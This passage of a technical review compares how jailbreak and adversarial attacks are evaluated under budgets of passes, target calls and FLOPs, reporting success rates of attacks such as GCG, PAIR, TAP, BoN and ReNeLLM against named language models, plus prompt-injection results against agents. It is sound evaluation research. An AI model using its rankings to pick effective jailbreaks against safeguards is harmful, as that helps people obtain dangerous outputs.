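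Some versions of FAB and CW make two backward passes when one would be enough. If an iteration takes three passes instead of two, the cap allows 667 iterations instead of 1,000, so the attack looks weaker than it is.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors and describe three. One program crashes unless all its starting images already fool the classifier. Another fails on certain category labels when it processes images in batches, and a third tries to use data outside the valid range. Users will notice these errors because they make the attack crash. A version that runs normally but produces poor results is more dangerous, because its user may conclude that the defense is strong.

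For example, the version of APGD in TorchAttacks, another library, was among the best when it attacked one image at a time. But in the main experiments, which used batches of 128 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it can't have searched for adversarial examples. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended classifier presumably comes from images that the classifier already got wrong.

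According to the formula, that run should have an optimality of zero, but its published score is 66%. On the same classifier, AdvLib's version of CW fooled the model on every image and scored 61%, less than an attack that did nothing. The published scores for failed attacks therefore don't seem to follow the published definition, and the ranking of the weaker attacks is unreliable. The top-ranked attacks are less affected, since most of them succeeded on all or nearly all images.

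### Similar passes, very different times

The extended version of the AttackBench paper gives passes and running times for each classifier. These are four of its results for the classifier with obscured gradients, where the measure is the largest single change:

| Attack and source | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds | ASR | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, AdvLib | 1,000 | 990 | 45.6 | 100% | 95.8% |
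| APGD, developers' code | 668 | 648 | 306.1 | 100% | 93.2% |
| CW, AdvLib | 594 | 594 | 36.8 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| CW, ART | 1,324 | 645 | 1,893.7 | 63.4% | 57.9% |

The ASR here includes successful attacks with changes of any size. The developers' version of APGD made a third fewer passes than AdvLib's but took 6.7 times as long. ART's version of CW made 1.7 times as many passes as AdvLib's, took 51 times as long and succeeded less often. A cap on passes therefore doesn't equalize time, even for two versions of the same attack on the same type of machine. The paper doesn't state how many images the times cover, so the ratios are more informative than the times themselves.

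This classifier is also an extreme case. Averaged over all five CIFAR-10 classifiers, the developers' APGD took 339 seconds and AdvLib's took 126, a ratio of 2.7, compared with 6.7 on this classifier alone. For CW, the averages are 1,653 seconds for ART and 106 for AdvLib, a ratio of about 16 compared with 51. The two versions of CW have nearly the same average optimality, 62.4% for ART and 63.0% for AdvLib. AdvLib's version scored 94.9% on one classifier and 0.6% on another. The generous scores for failure probably raise ART's average.

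The conference paper leaves out the results for individual classifiers. Its summary table lists 711.5 seconds for the developers' APGD and 2,314.4 seconds for ART's CW. Comparing the table with the extended version shows that these times are for the slowest of the five classifiers, while the numbers of passes are averages over all five. Dividing the times by the passes would therefore make the attacks look slower per pass than they were.

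### What a cap on passes leaves out

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD has to run again for each perturbation limit, as in the 2019 comparison with CW. AttackBench needs the smallest successful perturbation for every image, so it has to run these attacks repeatedly.

The search uses ten runs per image. When the limit applies to the largest single change, the search starts at one brightness step and doubles the limit until the attack succeeds. If the attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 steps and succeeds at 8, the smallest limit that works is between 4 and 8. Each of the six remaining runs halves that interval, narrowing it to one-sixteenth of a step.

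All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so at two passes per iteration, each run gets about 100 iterations. An attack that looks for the smallest change directly can use 1,000 iterations in one search. Carlini and colleagues say convergence can take 1,000 iterations, so some of the fixed-budget attacks may have stopped too early. APGD does very well despite having fewer iterations. A tester who only needs robust accuracy at 8/255 could use all 2,000 passes on that limit, but AttackBench's ranking doesn't show which attack would then be best.

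The cap also counts forward and backward passes equally, although a backward pass usually takes more computation. If it takes twice as much, an attack that makes 1,000 passes of each kind does the work of 3,000 forward passes. ART's version of EAD, with 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes, would also stay within the cap but do the work of 3,664 forward passes, which is 22% more.

An attack also doesn't have to compute a whole pass in every iteration. A classifier processes an image in layers, and the image changes only slightly from one iteration to the next, so an attack could keep some layers' results from the previous iteration and recompute the rest. Suppose it computes every layer in one iteration out of ten and does half the work in the other nine. Ten iterations then take the work of 5.5 full ones, so the computation normally needed for 1,000 iterations would be enough for about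 1,800. Whether the attack gets stronger depends on how much accuracy it loses by reusing old results. AttackBench can't measure this trade-off properly because it counts only runs of the whole model. A fair test would have to count the work done in each layer.

An attack can use fewer passes than the cap allows, but AttackBench doesn't score it higher for doing so. On one of the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the developers' version of targeted APGD scored 99.8% for the largest single change, using 1,573 passes and 416 seconds. One version of an attack called Trust Region scored 91.4% with 65 passes in under ten seconds. Both fooled the classifier on every image, but Trust Region needed larger changes.

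Targeted APGD is the better choice for a final test of a defense. Someone who wants to check hundreds of classifiers quickly might prefer Trust Region, which might well come first at a cap of 100 passes, but a single ranking at 2,000 passes can't show whether it would. AttackBench already counts every pass and records the best change found, so it could save the best result at 20, 200 and 2,000 passes and draw a success-budget curve for each attack. However, many attacks set their step sizes according to the total number of iterations, so stopping one after 200 passes could make it look weaker than if it had been configured for 200 from the start.

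## Equal numbers of target calls in attacks on language models

AttackBench can count passes because its program sits between the attack and the classifier. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial language model, which runs on its owner's computers and returns only text. He and colleagues' protocol, Fair-ASR, therefore gives every attack the same number of target calls per request.

Published comparisons can give attacks very different numbers of target calls. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss one in which the Generation Exploitation attack succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation picked the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got only one.

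They also sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single try of the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier study stayed below 60%.

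He and colleagues give three reasons for choosing target calls as the common budget. Every black-box attack must query the target, but only some use a helper model, a judge or gradients. Providers restrict access with quotas and rate limits, and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Target calls are also easy to count, even for a closed model.

### Success within a budget of calls

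ASR@B is the share of requests that an attack breaks within B target calls. A second measure, average target calls (ATC), is the mean number of calls per request. The attack stops at its first success, and a request that it never breaks counts as B calls. Here is an example with five requests:

| Request | First success | Calls counted if B = 5 | Calls counted if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 1 | 1 | 1 |
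| 2 | Call 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Call 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Call 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | Never | 5 | 10 |
| ASR@B | | 60% | 80% |
| ATC | | 3.4 | 5.2 |

The ATC rises from 3.4 to 5.2 although the attack hasn't changed, so ATC figures are comparable only if they use the same cap. ATC also differs from the number of calls per success. With a cap of 10, the attack makes 26 calls and breaks four requests, which is 6.5 calls per success.

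ATC also depends on the whole success-budget curve:

ATC = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1))

where ASR@0 is zero. With a cap of five, this gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.4. An attack can therefore have a lower ATC than a rival because it succeeds early, even if the rival breaks more requests by the end.

Fair-ASR counts refusals, blocked responses and failed generations as target calls. It also counts calls that an attack makes to practice on the target before its main search.

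### Eleven attacks with up to 100 calls

He and colleagues re-evaluated 11 attacks. Three use fixed, hand-written templates, and one, Best-of-N (BoN), sends randomly altered versions of the request. The other seven use a helper model to write or revise prompts. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. The attacks used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, both standard collections, and the model LlamaGuard4 judged the responses.

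Every attack had up to 100 target calls per request, but the template attacks stopped when they ran out of templates. All the helper-driven attacks used the same small helper, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers repeated the tests with a Mistral model of similar size. These are the HarmBench results with the Qwen helper:

| Attack | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, gpt-oss-120b | ASR, GPT-4o | Mean ASR, five targets | Mean ATC |
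|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, 8 templates | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | |
| CipherChat, 5 templates | 84.5% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | |
| DeepInception, 8 templates | 56.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 24.1% | |
| BoN | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
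| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |

Simple attacks did well. Eight CodeAttack templates broke more requests on average than 100 calls of any helper-driven attack except ReNeLLM. BoN did too, without making any attacker calls. Rainbow Teaming's 0% against gpt-oss-120b looks odd, because it broke 47% of the JailbreakBench requests against the same model, and 22% on HarmBench with the Mistral helper. But replacing the zero with 47% would only raise its average to 75.3%, still below BoN's.

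The ranking of TAP and BoN depends on the call budget. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP leads by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but BoN leads by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100 calls. Against GPT-4o, however, TAP still leads at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

The JailbreakBench averages over all five targets show more changes of rank:

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | BoN | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
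| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

On these averages, ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget, so the budget only changes the order below it. Among all eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, PAIR is last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

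Some of the differences are small. He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times and found that the general shapes of the curves were stable, but some attacks' intervals overlapped. The resampling doesn't measure the variation between runs of the same attack, which may be considerable. The paper gives two sets of HarmBench results for BoN. These should match, since BoN has no helper model to change, but its ASR against gpt-oss-20b is 92.0% in one table and 85.5% in the other.

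Some of the ATC figures for the Mistral helper also conflict with the definition. For example, GPTFuzzer broke only 3% of the JailbreakBench requests against gpt-oss-120b, so the 97% it failed to break should alone add 97 calls to the average, but its reported ATC is 61.4. Perhaps the researchers recorded the actual number of calls for searches that gave up early. The HarmBench figures in the table above don't have this problem.

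ReNeLLM's lead nearly disappears against newer models. He and colleagues also tested four of the attacks on three closed models, with 100 JailbreakBench requests, a cap of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack, 8 templates | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| BoN | 7% | 2% | 12% |

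On average, TAP leads ReNeLLM 29.2% to 28.2% at 15 calls, but ReNeLLM leads 35.3% to 35.0% at 20. Templates that broke older models work less well on newer ones. The change of judge probably explains little of CodeAttack's decline, since its ASR against gpt-oss-20b was 86% with GPT-4o as the judge and 89% with LlamaGuard4.

The number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking of targets. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes tests of seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks in which a web page contains a prompt injection. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks and against Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05%. When the attacker could revise the injection over up to 64 attempts, the success rates were 65.23% and 30.66%, respectively. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt results would choose GPT-5.5, the more vulnerable of the two to repeated attempts.

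### Target calls and attacker calls

An attack can save target calls by making its helper do more work. To examine this trade-off, He and colleagues set a success rate and find the smallest target-call budget at which each attack reaches it. They then record the average number of attacker calls the attack makes within that budget. These pairs of numbers are for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, with target calls first:

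| Attack | To reach 30% | To reach 60% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 and 17.5 | 1 and 17.5 | 4 and 30.3 |
| TAP | 2 and 7.4 | 8 and 16.6 | 89 and 58.5 |
| PAIR | 3 and 2.3 | 13 and 7.1 | Not reached |
| Rainbow Teaming | 3 and 3.5 | 11 and 7.5 | 82 and 20.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 and 6.5 | 14 and 17.2 | Not reached |
| GPTFuzzer | 5 and 5.5 | 53 and 29.6 | Not reached |

(PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call. Its attacker figures are lower because they are averages that include requests it broke early, while the target figures are caps.)

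At 60%, the Pareto front consists of ReNeLLM, TAP, Rainbow Teaming and PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo isn't on it because PAIR needs fewer attacker calls and fewer target calls. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming remain. TAP drops out because ReNeLLM reaches that rate with fewer calls of both kinds. ReNeLLM makes so many attacker calls because its helper rewrites a prompt up to ten times, until a filter accepts it, before ReNeLLM contacts the target. The filter is also a language model, but its calls aren't counted in either total.

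He and colleagues conclude that no helper-driven attack was efficient in both kinds of call. These results support that conclusion, but the evidence is weaker in their other test, which used Llama-3.1-70B as the target, the Mistral helper and HarmBench requests. To reach 60% there, ReNeLLM needed one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. ReNeLLM therefore needed the fewest target calls of any attack and only about 1% more attacker calls than the lowest number.

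The relative prices of attacker and target calls can determine which attack on a Pareto front to choose. To reach 60% against Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM makes one target call and 17.5 attacker calls per request, while PAIR makes about 7.1 of each on average. If an attacker call costs r times as much as a target call, ReNeLLM costs as much as 1 + 17.5r target calls per request, and PAIR as much as 7.1 + 7.1r. ReNeLLM is cheaper if r is below about 0.6, which is likely when a small helper attacks a large commercial model. The calculation leaves out the filter and uses the same price for all calls to the same model.

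### What a count of target calls leaves out

That last assumption is often wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that the number of target calls doesn't measure token use or price. In their experiments, models that reason before answering could generate up to 3,072 tokens per call, and other models up to 1,024.

*SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injections, reports both the number of target calls and the dollar cost of successful attacks. On the undefended model, a successful attack took 109 target calls and cost $5.92 on average. After the training, it took 227 calls and cost $34.90. The number of calls roughly doubled, but the cost rose almost sixfold because the cost per call went from about 5 cents to 15. Counting only target calls would greatly underestimate how much the training raised the cost of a successful attack.

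The count of eight calls for CodeAttack also excludes the work of writing its templates, including any calls its developers made while deciding which to keep. Attackers can ignore that work if they download the existing templates, but they have to count it if a provider blocks those templates and they need new ones.

The protocol also does not cover attacks that take place over several turns of conversation. Each Fair-ASR call sends the target a single prompt with no earlier messages. In a ten-turn conversation, the target gives ten responses and usually processes all the earlier messages again at every turn. Counting the conversation as one call would understate the computation it requires, while counting it as ten would ignore that the later calls are longer.

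### Why rankings cross

The success-budget curves of two attacks can cross if one attack breaks easy requests quickly but rarely breaks hard ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some cases must have been much harder than others, or the attempts on the same case too similar. A single-attempt score cannot show how success changes with more attempts. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's document for Opus 4.8 showed results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

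A Beta distribution is a convenient model of unequal difficulty. It describes how the chance of success per try varies across requests, with two parameters, a and b. The average chance is a/(a + b), and a small a means that many requests have a chance close to zero. If tries are independent, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

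For large N, the unbroken share is roughly C × N^(−a), where C is a constant that depends on a and b. Multiplying the number of tries by 100 divides this share by about 10 if a is 0.5, and by about 10,000 if a is 2.

Suppose attack P's chances follow Beta(0.5, 2) and attack Q's follow Beta(2, 18):

| Tries | Requests broken by P | Requests broken by Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 61% | 58% |
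| 100 | 87% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

P is twice as successful as Q on the first try, but Q overtakes it at the 13th. P has a better than even chance per try on about 12% of requests, and it succeeds on most of these on the first try. But its chance is below 1% on another 15% of requests, which limits its gains from later tries. Hardly any requests are easy for Q, but its chance is below 1% on only 1.5% of requests.

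The TAP and BoN results follow a similar pattern. Between five and 100 calls to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP's unbroken share falls from 39.5% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.6, while BoN's falls from 56.5% to 4.0%, a factor of 14. The Beta model can't fully explain this because TAP revises its prompts based on earlier answers, so its tries aren't independent. TAP may do worse than BoN at 100 calls because its revisions stop producing new ideas.

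### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Testing an attack with 1,000 tries per request is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta model for this. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Make a small number of tries, n, on every request and count the successes.
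2. Find the values of a and b that make those counts most likely.
3. Multiply the share of requests still unbroken after n tries by (n/N)^a to predict the share after N tries.

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and a is 0.3, the predicted share still unbroken after 1,000 tries is 40% × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%, so the predicted ASR is about 80%. The last step uses b only indirectly, through the estimate of a, so errors in b affect the prediction less.

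A simpler method would use each request's observed success rate, p, to calculate the chance of at least one success in N tries as 1 − (1 − p)^N, but this fails on hard requests. If a request has a 0.5% chance per try, there is a 61% chance that 100 tries all fail. The simple method then predicts that the request will never break, although 1,000 tries would break it more than 99% of the time. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, observing no successes does not establish that the true probability is zero. SABER handles these requests better because it uses the other results to estimate how many requests with no observed successes have a low but nonzero chance of success.

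Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. These are four of the 12 combinations:

| Attack and target | Judge | True ASR at 1,000 tries | SABER | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
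| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | General language model | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The average makes the predictions look slightly better than they are, because it includes cases like the last one, where the attack had already broken every request and there was nothing left to predict. SABER's largest error was 6.1 points. The average error also grew when there were fewer requests to learn from, reaching 2.9 points with 40.

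The first two rows show another reversal. Text augmentation, which makes small random changes to the letters of a prompt, had a lower ASR than ADV-LLM on the first try but overtook it by the 15th.

SABER can also estimate how many tries an attack needs to reach a given success rate, though less accurately. From 200 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the number needed to reach 95% in three cases. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. (They write that a small a means risk rises rapidly with more tries, but by their own formula it rises slowly.)

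### Disagreement about the shape of the curve

If an attack on a request has the same chance of success on every try, the probability that all tries have failed falls exponentially with the number of tries. With a 10% chance of success, it is 90% after one try, 81% after two and 35% after ten. The average of this probability over many requests often falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower fall to the hardest requests. They prove that the average follows a power law if the number of requests with chances of success near zero also follows one and, under mild conditions, only if it does.

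Jailbreaking data for several models fitted this explanation. For Llama 3 8B, however, the share of requests still unbroken fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to there being no very hard requests, since the attack broke every request within the allowed number of tries.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. They sampled many responses to each prompt, with and without text designed to weaken the model's safeguards. Without that text, the unbroken share followed a power law. With it, the share fell exponentially against weaker models:

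unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where k is the number of samples and C, ν and μ are constants. The exponential term appears if even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. If that minimum is 1%, the last factor is about 0.37 after 100 samples and 0.00004 after 1,000. Against a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve remained close to a power law even under attack.

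In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both forms. Biroli made up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 requests and measured the exponent at different points of the curve. It rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred, rather than settling at a fixed value. The exponential drop came later, and Biroli attributes it to the limited number of test requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that request's exponential decline. When Biroli included more requests, the drop began later.

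This is partly compatible with Halder and colleagues' explanation. An attack that makes the hardest request easier would make the exponential drop appear earlier, within the number of samples they tested. The two explanations differ in their predictions for a larger and more varied set of requests. If Biroli is right, the drop would keep moving to higher numbers of tries, and someone who used the exponential formula for new requests would overestimate the attack.

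Biroli also compared a new formula with SABER's Beta distribution, using up to 100 tries to predict the results at up to 10,000. The Beta predictions of the share of requests left unbroken were off by a factor of 1.7 for one small model and almost 2 for another, compared with about 1.2 for the new formula. This is compatible with SABER's small errors in percentage points, because a prediction of 1% when 0.5% of requests are unbroken is off by a factor of two but only half a percentage point. SABER is good enough to tell whether an attack will break 80% or 95% of requests, but less reliable for estimating how many will survive a very long attack.

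With so many tries, a judge's mistakes become a serious problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request. When people checked answers from one of Biroli's target models, they found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Biroli's formula predicted the curve well with either judge, but the curve is based on the judge's verdicts, so the formula may not predict harm accurately.

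### Succeeding once or every time

ASR@B counts a request as broken if any try succeeds. Other researchers require every try to succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the usual names for these measures in tests of AI agents: pass@k for at least one success in k tries, and pass^k for success in all k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

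The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose attack R has a 50% chance on every request, and attack S has a 90% chance on half the requests and a 10% chance on the other half:

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in ten tries | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| Ten successes in ten tries | 0.1% | 17.4% |

The any-success measure shows whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, so it suits cases where one harmful answer is enough. At large k, its value depends mostly on the requests with the lowest chances of success. The every-success measure shows how reliably an attack works, which matters to someone who shares a prompt with others or builds it into an automated system. Its value depends mostly on the requests with the highest chances of success.

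Researchers can calculate both from the same recorded tries. If an attack succeeded on c of m tries for a request, the estimates are

at least one success in k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the m − c failures) ÷ (ways to choose k of all m tries)

success on all k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of all m tries)

With two successes in ten tries and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of tries. Both tries failed in 28 of the pairs and both succeeded in one, so the estimates are 38% for at least one success and 2% for two. The method requires independent tries and can't estimate results for more tries than the researcher made, which is why Feng and colleagues needed a model to estimate results for 1,000 tries.

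In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply the every-success requirement to four jailbreaks, including BoN, PAIR and TAP. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one out of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. PAIR still ranked above TAP, and TAP above BoN.

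These results are mainly about the judge, a language model that could give different verdicts on the same answer. When the researchers removed this randomness, the difference between one verdict and ten disappeared. The experiment therefore gives little evidence on whether the target would give a harmful answer every time. The sample may also have been small, since the paper mentions a set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts, changing one result moves a single run's ASR by 10 percentage points.

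Monteuuis and colleagues found that an attack's final ASR was 12 to 30 points higher if, during the search, it kept only prompts that had passed ten times in a row. Each of those checks uses another target call, so a fair comparison has to count them all against the attack's budget.

They also asked two commercial models 20 harmless questions ten times each, at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. He and colleagues used that setting and tried each template once, assuming a repeat would add nothing. Against some commercial models, a second try with the same template might succeed after the first failed.

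## Converting every cost into arithmetic operations

If two attacks send the target the same number of prompts, a budget of target calls treats them as equal, even if one spends hours computing gradients and the other takes its prompts from a list. To include all the computation, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi et al., June 2026) converts every run of the target, the helper model and the judge into FLOPs and adds them up.

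Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that FLOPs probably track the cost of running a hosted model and depend less on the quality of the attack's code than running time does.

### The operations in one attempt

A language model uses each of its parameters about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore takes about

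2 × parameters × tokens

operations, where the tokens include both the prompt and the response. A backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4 × parameters × tokens. Both formulas are standard approximations from research on training.

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations per token, so 500 tokens take 8 trillion operations, or 8 TFLOPs. (Hardware makers use a similar abbreviation for trillions of operations per second, but here it means a total.) In this made-up attempt, a helper writes a prompt, the target answers it and a judge reads the answer:

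| Model | Parameters | Tokens read and written | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 7 billion | 900 | 12.6 |
| Target | 8 billion | 500 | 8.0 |
| Judge | 8 billion | 800 | 12.8 |
| Total | | | 33.4 |

A count of target calls would record this attempt as one call, although the target does less than a quarter of the work.

GCG, the gradient-based attack, divides its computation very differently, with most of it going to testing candidate prompts. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens. Computing the gradient on the same target takes 1.6 TFLOPs for the forward pass and 3.2 for the backward pass. If GCG then tests 512 candidate prompts, those forward passes take another 819 TFLOPs. One step of GCG therefore needs as much arithmetic as about 25 attempts with the helper.

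The formulas give totals that are too low for long prompts because they leave out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this work adds less than 1% to the total for a 500-token prompt but roughly doubles it for a 60,000-token prompt. The backward formula is for training, which requires gradients for the model's parameters as well as its inputs. An attack needs only the input gradients, so software that skips the parameter gradients can halve the work of the backward pass.

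Caching can make a bigger difference. Suppose an attack tests 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens that all begin with the same 150 tokens. Processing every prompt in full takes 3,200 TFLOPs on the 8-billion-parameter model. Storing and reusing the results for the shared part reduces this to about 800. Beyer and colleagues account for caching, but other researchers sometimes don't, so FLOP totals from different papers may not be comparable.

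Counting operations can also show that a step adds little computation even when it adds many target calls. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG normally has the target generate only one response, at the end of the search, and that this response takes less than 0.01% of the attack's computation. Generating 100 more would add less than 1% to the FLOPs but increase the number of target responses from one to 101.

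One study tested moving some of an attack's computation from improving the prompt to collecting more responses. Across five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and four open models, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same FLOPs. In the best case, an attack reached the same success rate with a hundredth of the computation. The standard versions collected only one response per request, so part of the gain comes from counting the best of several tries.

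### Curves of risk against compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests an attack has broken, which they call risk, against the average computation it has used. Suppose each attempt takes 10 TFLOPs and the attack stops at its first success:

| Attempts allowed | Requests broken | Mean TFLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 45% | 17.0 |
| 3 | 55% | 22.5 |

The second attempt adds only 7 TFLOPs to the mean because 30% of the requests no longer need it. The curve crosses 50% halfway between the last two points, so the mean compute to 50% risk is about 19.8 TFLOPs. Some requests use more than this, since the 45% for which all three attempts fail use 30 TFLOPs each.

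The researchers tested GCG, PAIR and JailBroken on ten models from three families, using requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. JailBroken cycles through hand-written templates, while PAIR used a helper model with 7 billion parameters. The tests used ten random seeds and allowed up to ten steps per request.

On HarmBench, GCG, PAIR and the templates all succeeded on every request against the base version of Tulu3, a model with 8 billion parameters and no safety training, so a table of success rates would show them as equally effective. But to reach 50% risk, GCG needed 59.3 TFLOPs, PAIR 11.2 and the templates 9.2.

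The JailbreakBench results are similar. Each cell gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, followed by the success rate after ten steps:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 base | 60.0 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.0 (100%) |
| Tulu3 SFT | Not reached (34%) | Not reached (40%) | 51.8 (51%) |
| Tulu3 DPO | 482.9 (58%) | 88.6 (74%) | 37.1 (73%) |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 494.1 (58%) | 83.4 (78%) | 27.3 (88%) |
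| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 (98%) | 18.2 (99%) | 8.5 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 196.6 (79%) | 36.7 (96%) | 14.9 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 482.0 (67%) | 48.3 (94%) | 23.2 (93%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached (28%) | 37.6 (96%) | 24.2 (83%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 233.3 (63%) | 59.1 (74%) | 29.4 (84%) |

The four Tulu3 rows show successive stages of training. SFT trains the base model on example answers, DPO on people's preferences between answers, and RLVR on tasks with checkable results. The model is hardest to break after SFT and becomes easier to break again in the later stages, especially with templates. Against the DPO version, PAIR and the templates have almost the same success rate, but PAIR needs 2.4 times as much computation to reach 50% success.

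Some of the differences are too small to interpret. GCG needs 11 TFLOPs more against the RLVR version than against the DPO version, but that is a difference of 2%, and both figures have 95% intervals of more than ±20 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues nonetheless describe it as a notably higher barrier.

The SafeRL model is Qwen3 4B with additional safety training. Under PAIR attacks on HarmBench, it is less safe than the original model at low compute but safer at high compute.

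Safety training made the model more vulnerable to GCG. The original model never reached 50% risk on HarmBench, while SafeRL reached it after 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks written in ordinary language and so did not prepare the model for GCG's strings of odd tokens. The benefit of safety training also varied with the type of request. Under the template attack, reaching 50% risk on SafeRL took about five times as much compute for the hardest category of harm as for the easiest.

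"Not reached" means only that an attack did not reach 50% within ten steps. GCG commonly runs for hundreds of steps, so a longer run might well have passed 50%. The experiment must also have used a lighter version of GCG than usual or counted only part of its computation. Testing 512 candidates on an 8-billion-parameter model takes over 300 TFLOPs per step, even if caching leaves only 40 new tokens to process in each candidate. That is several times the 59.3 TFLOPs reported for the base model.

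### Larger models and costlier passes

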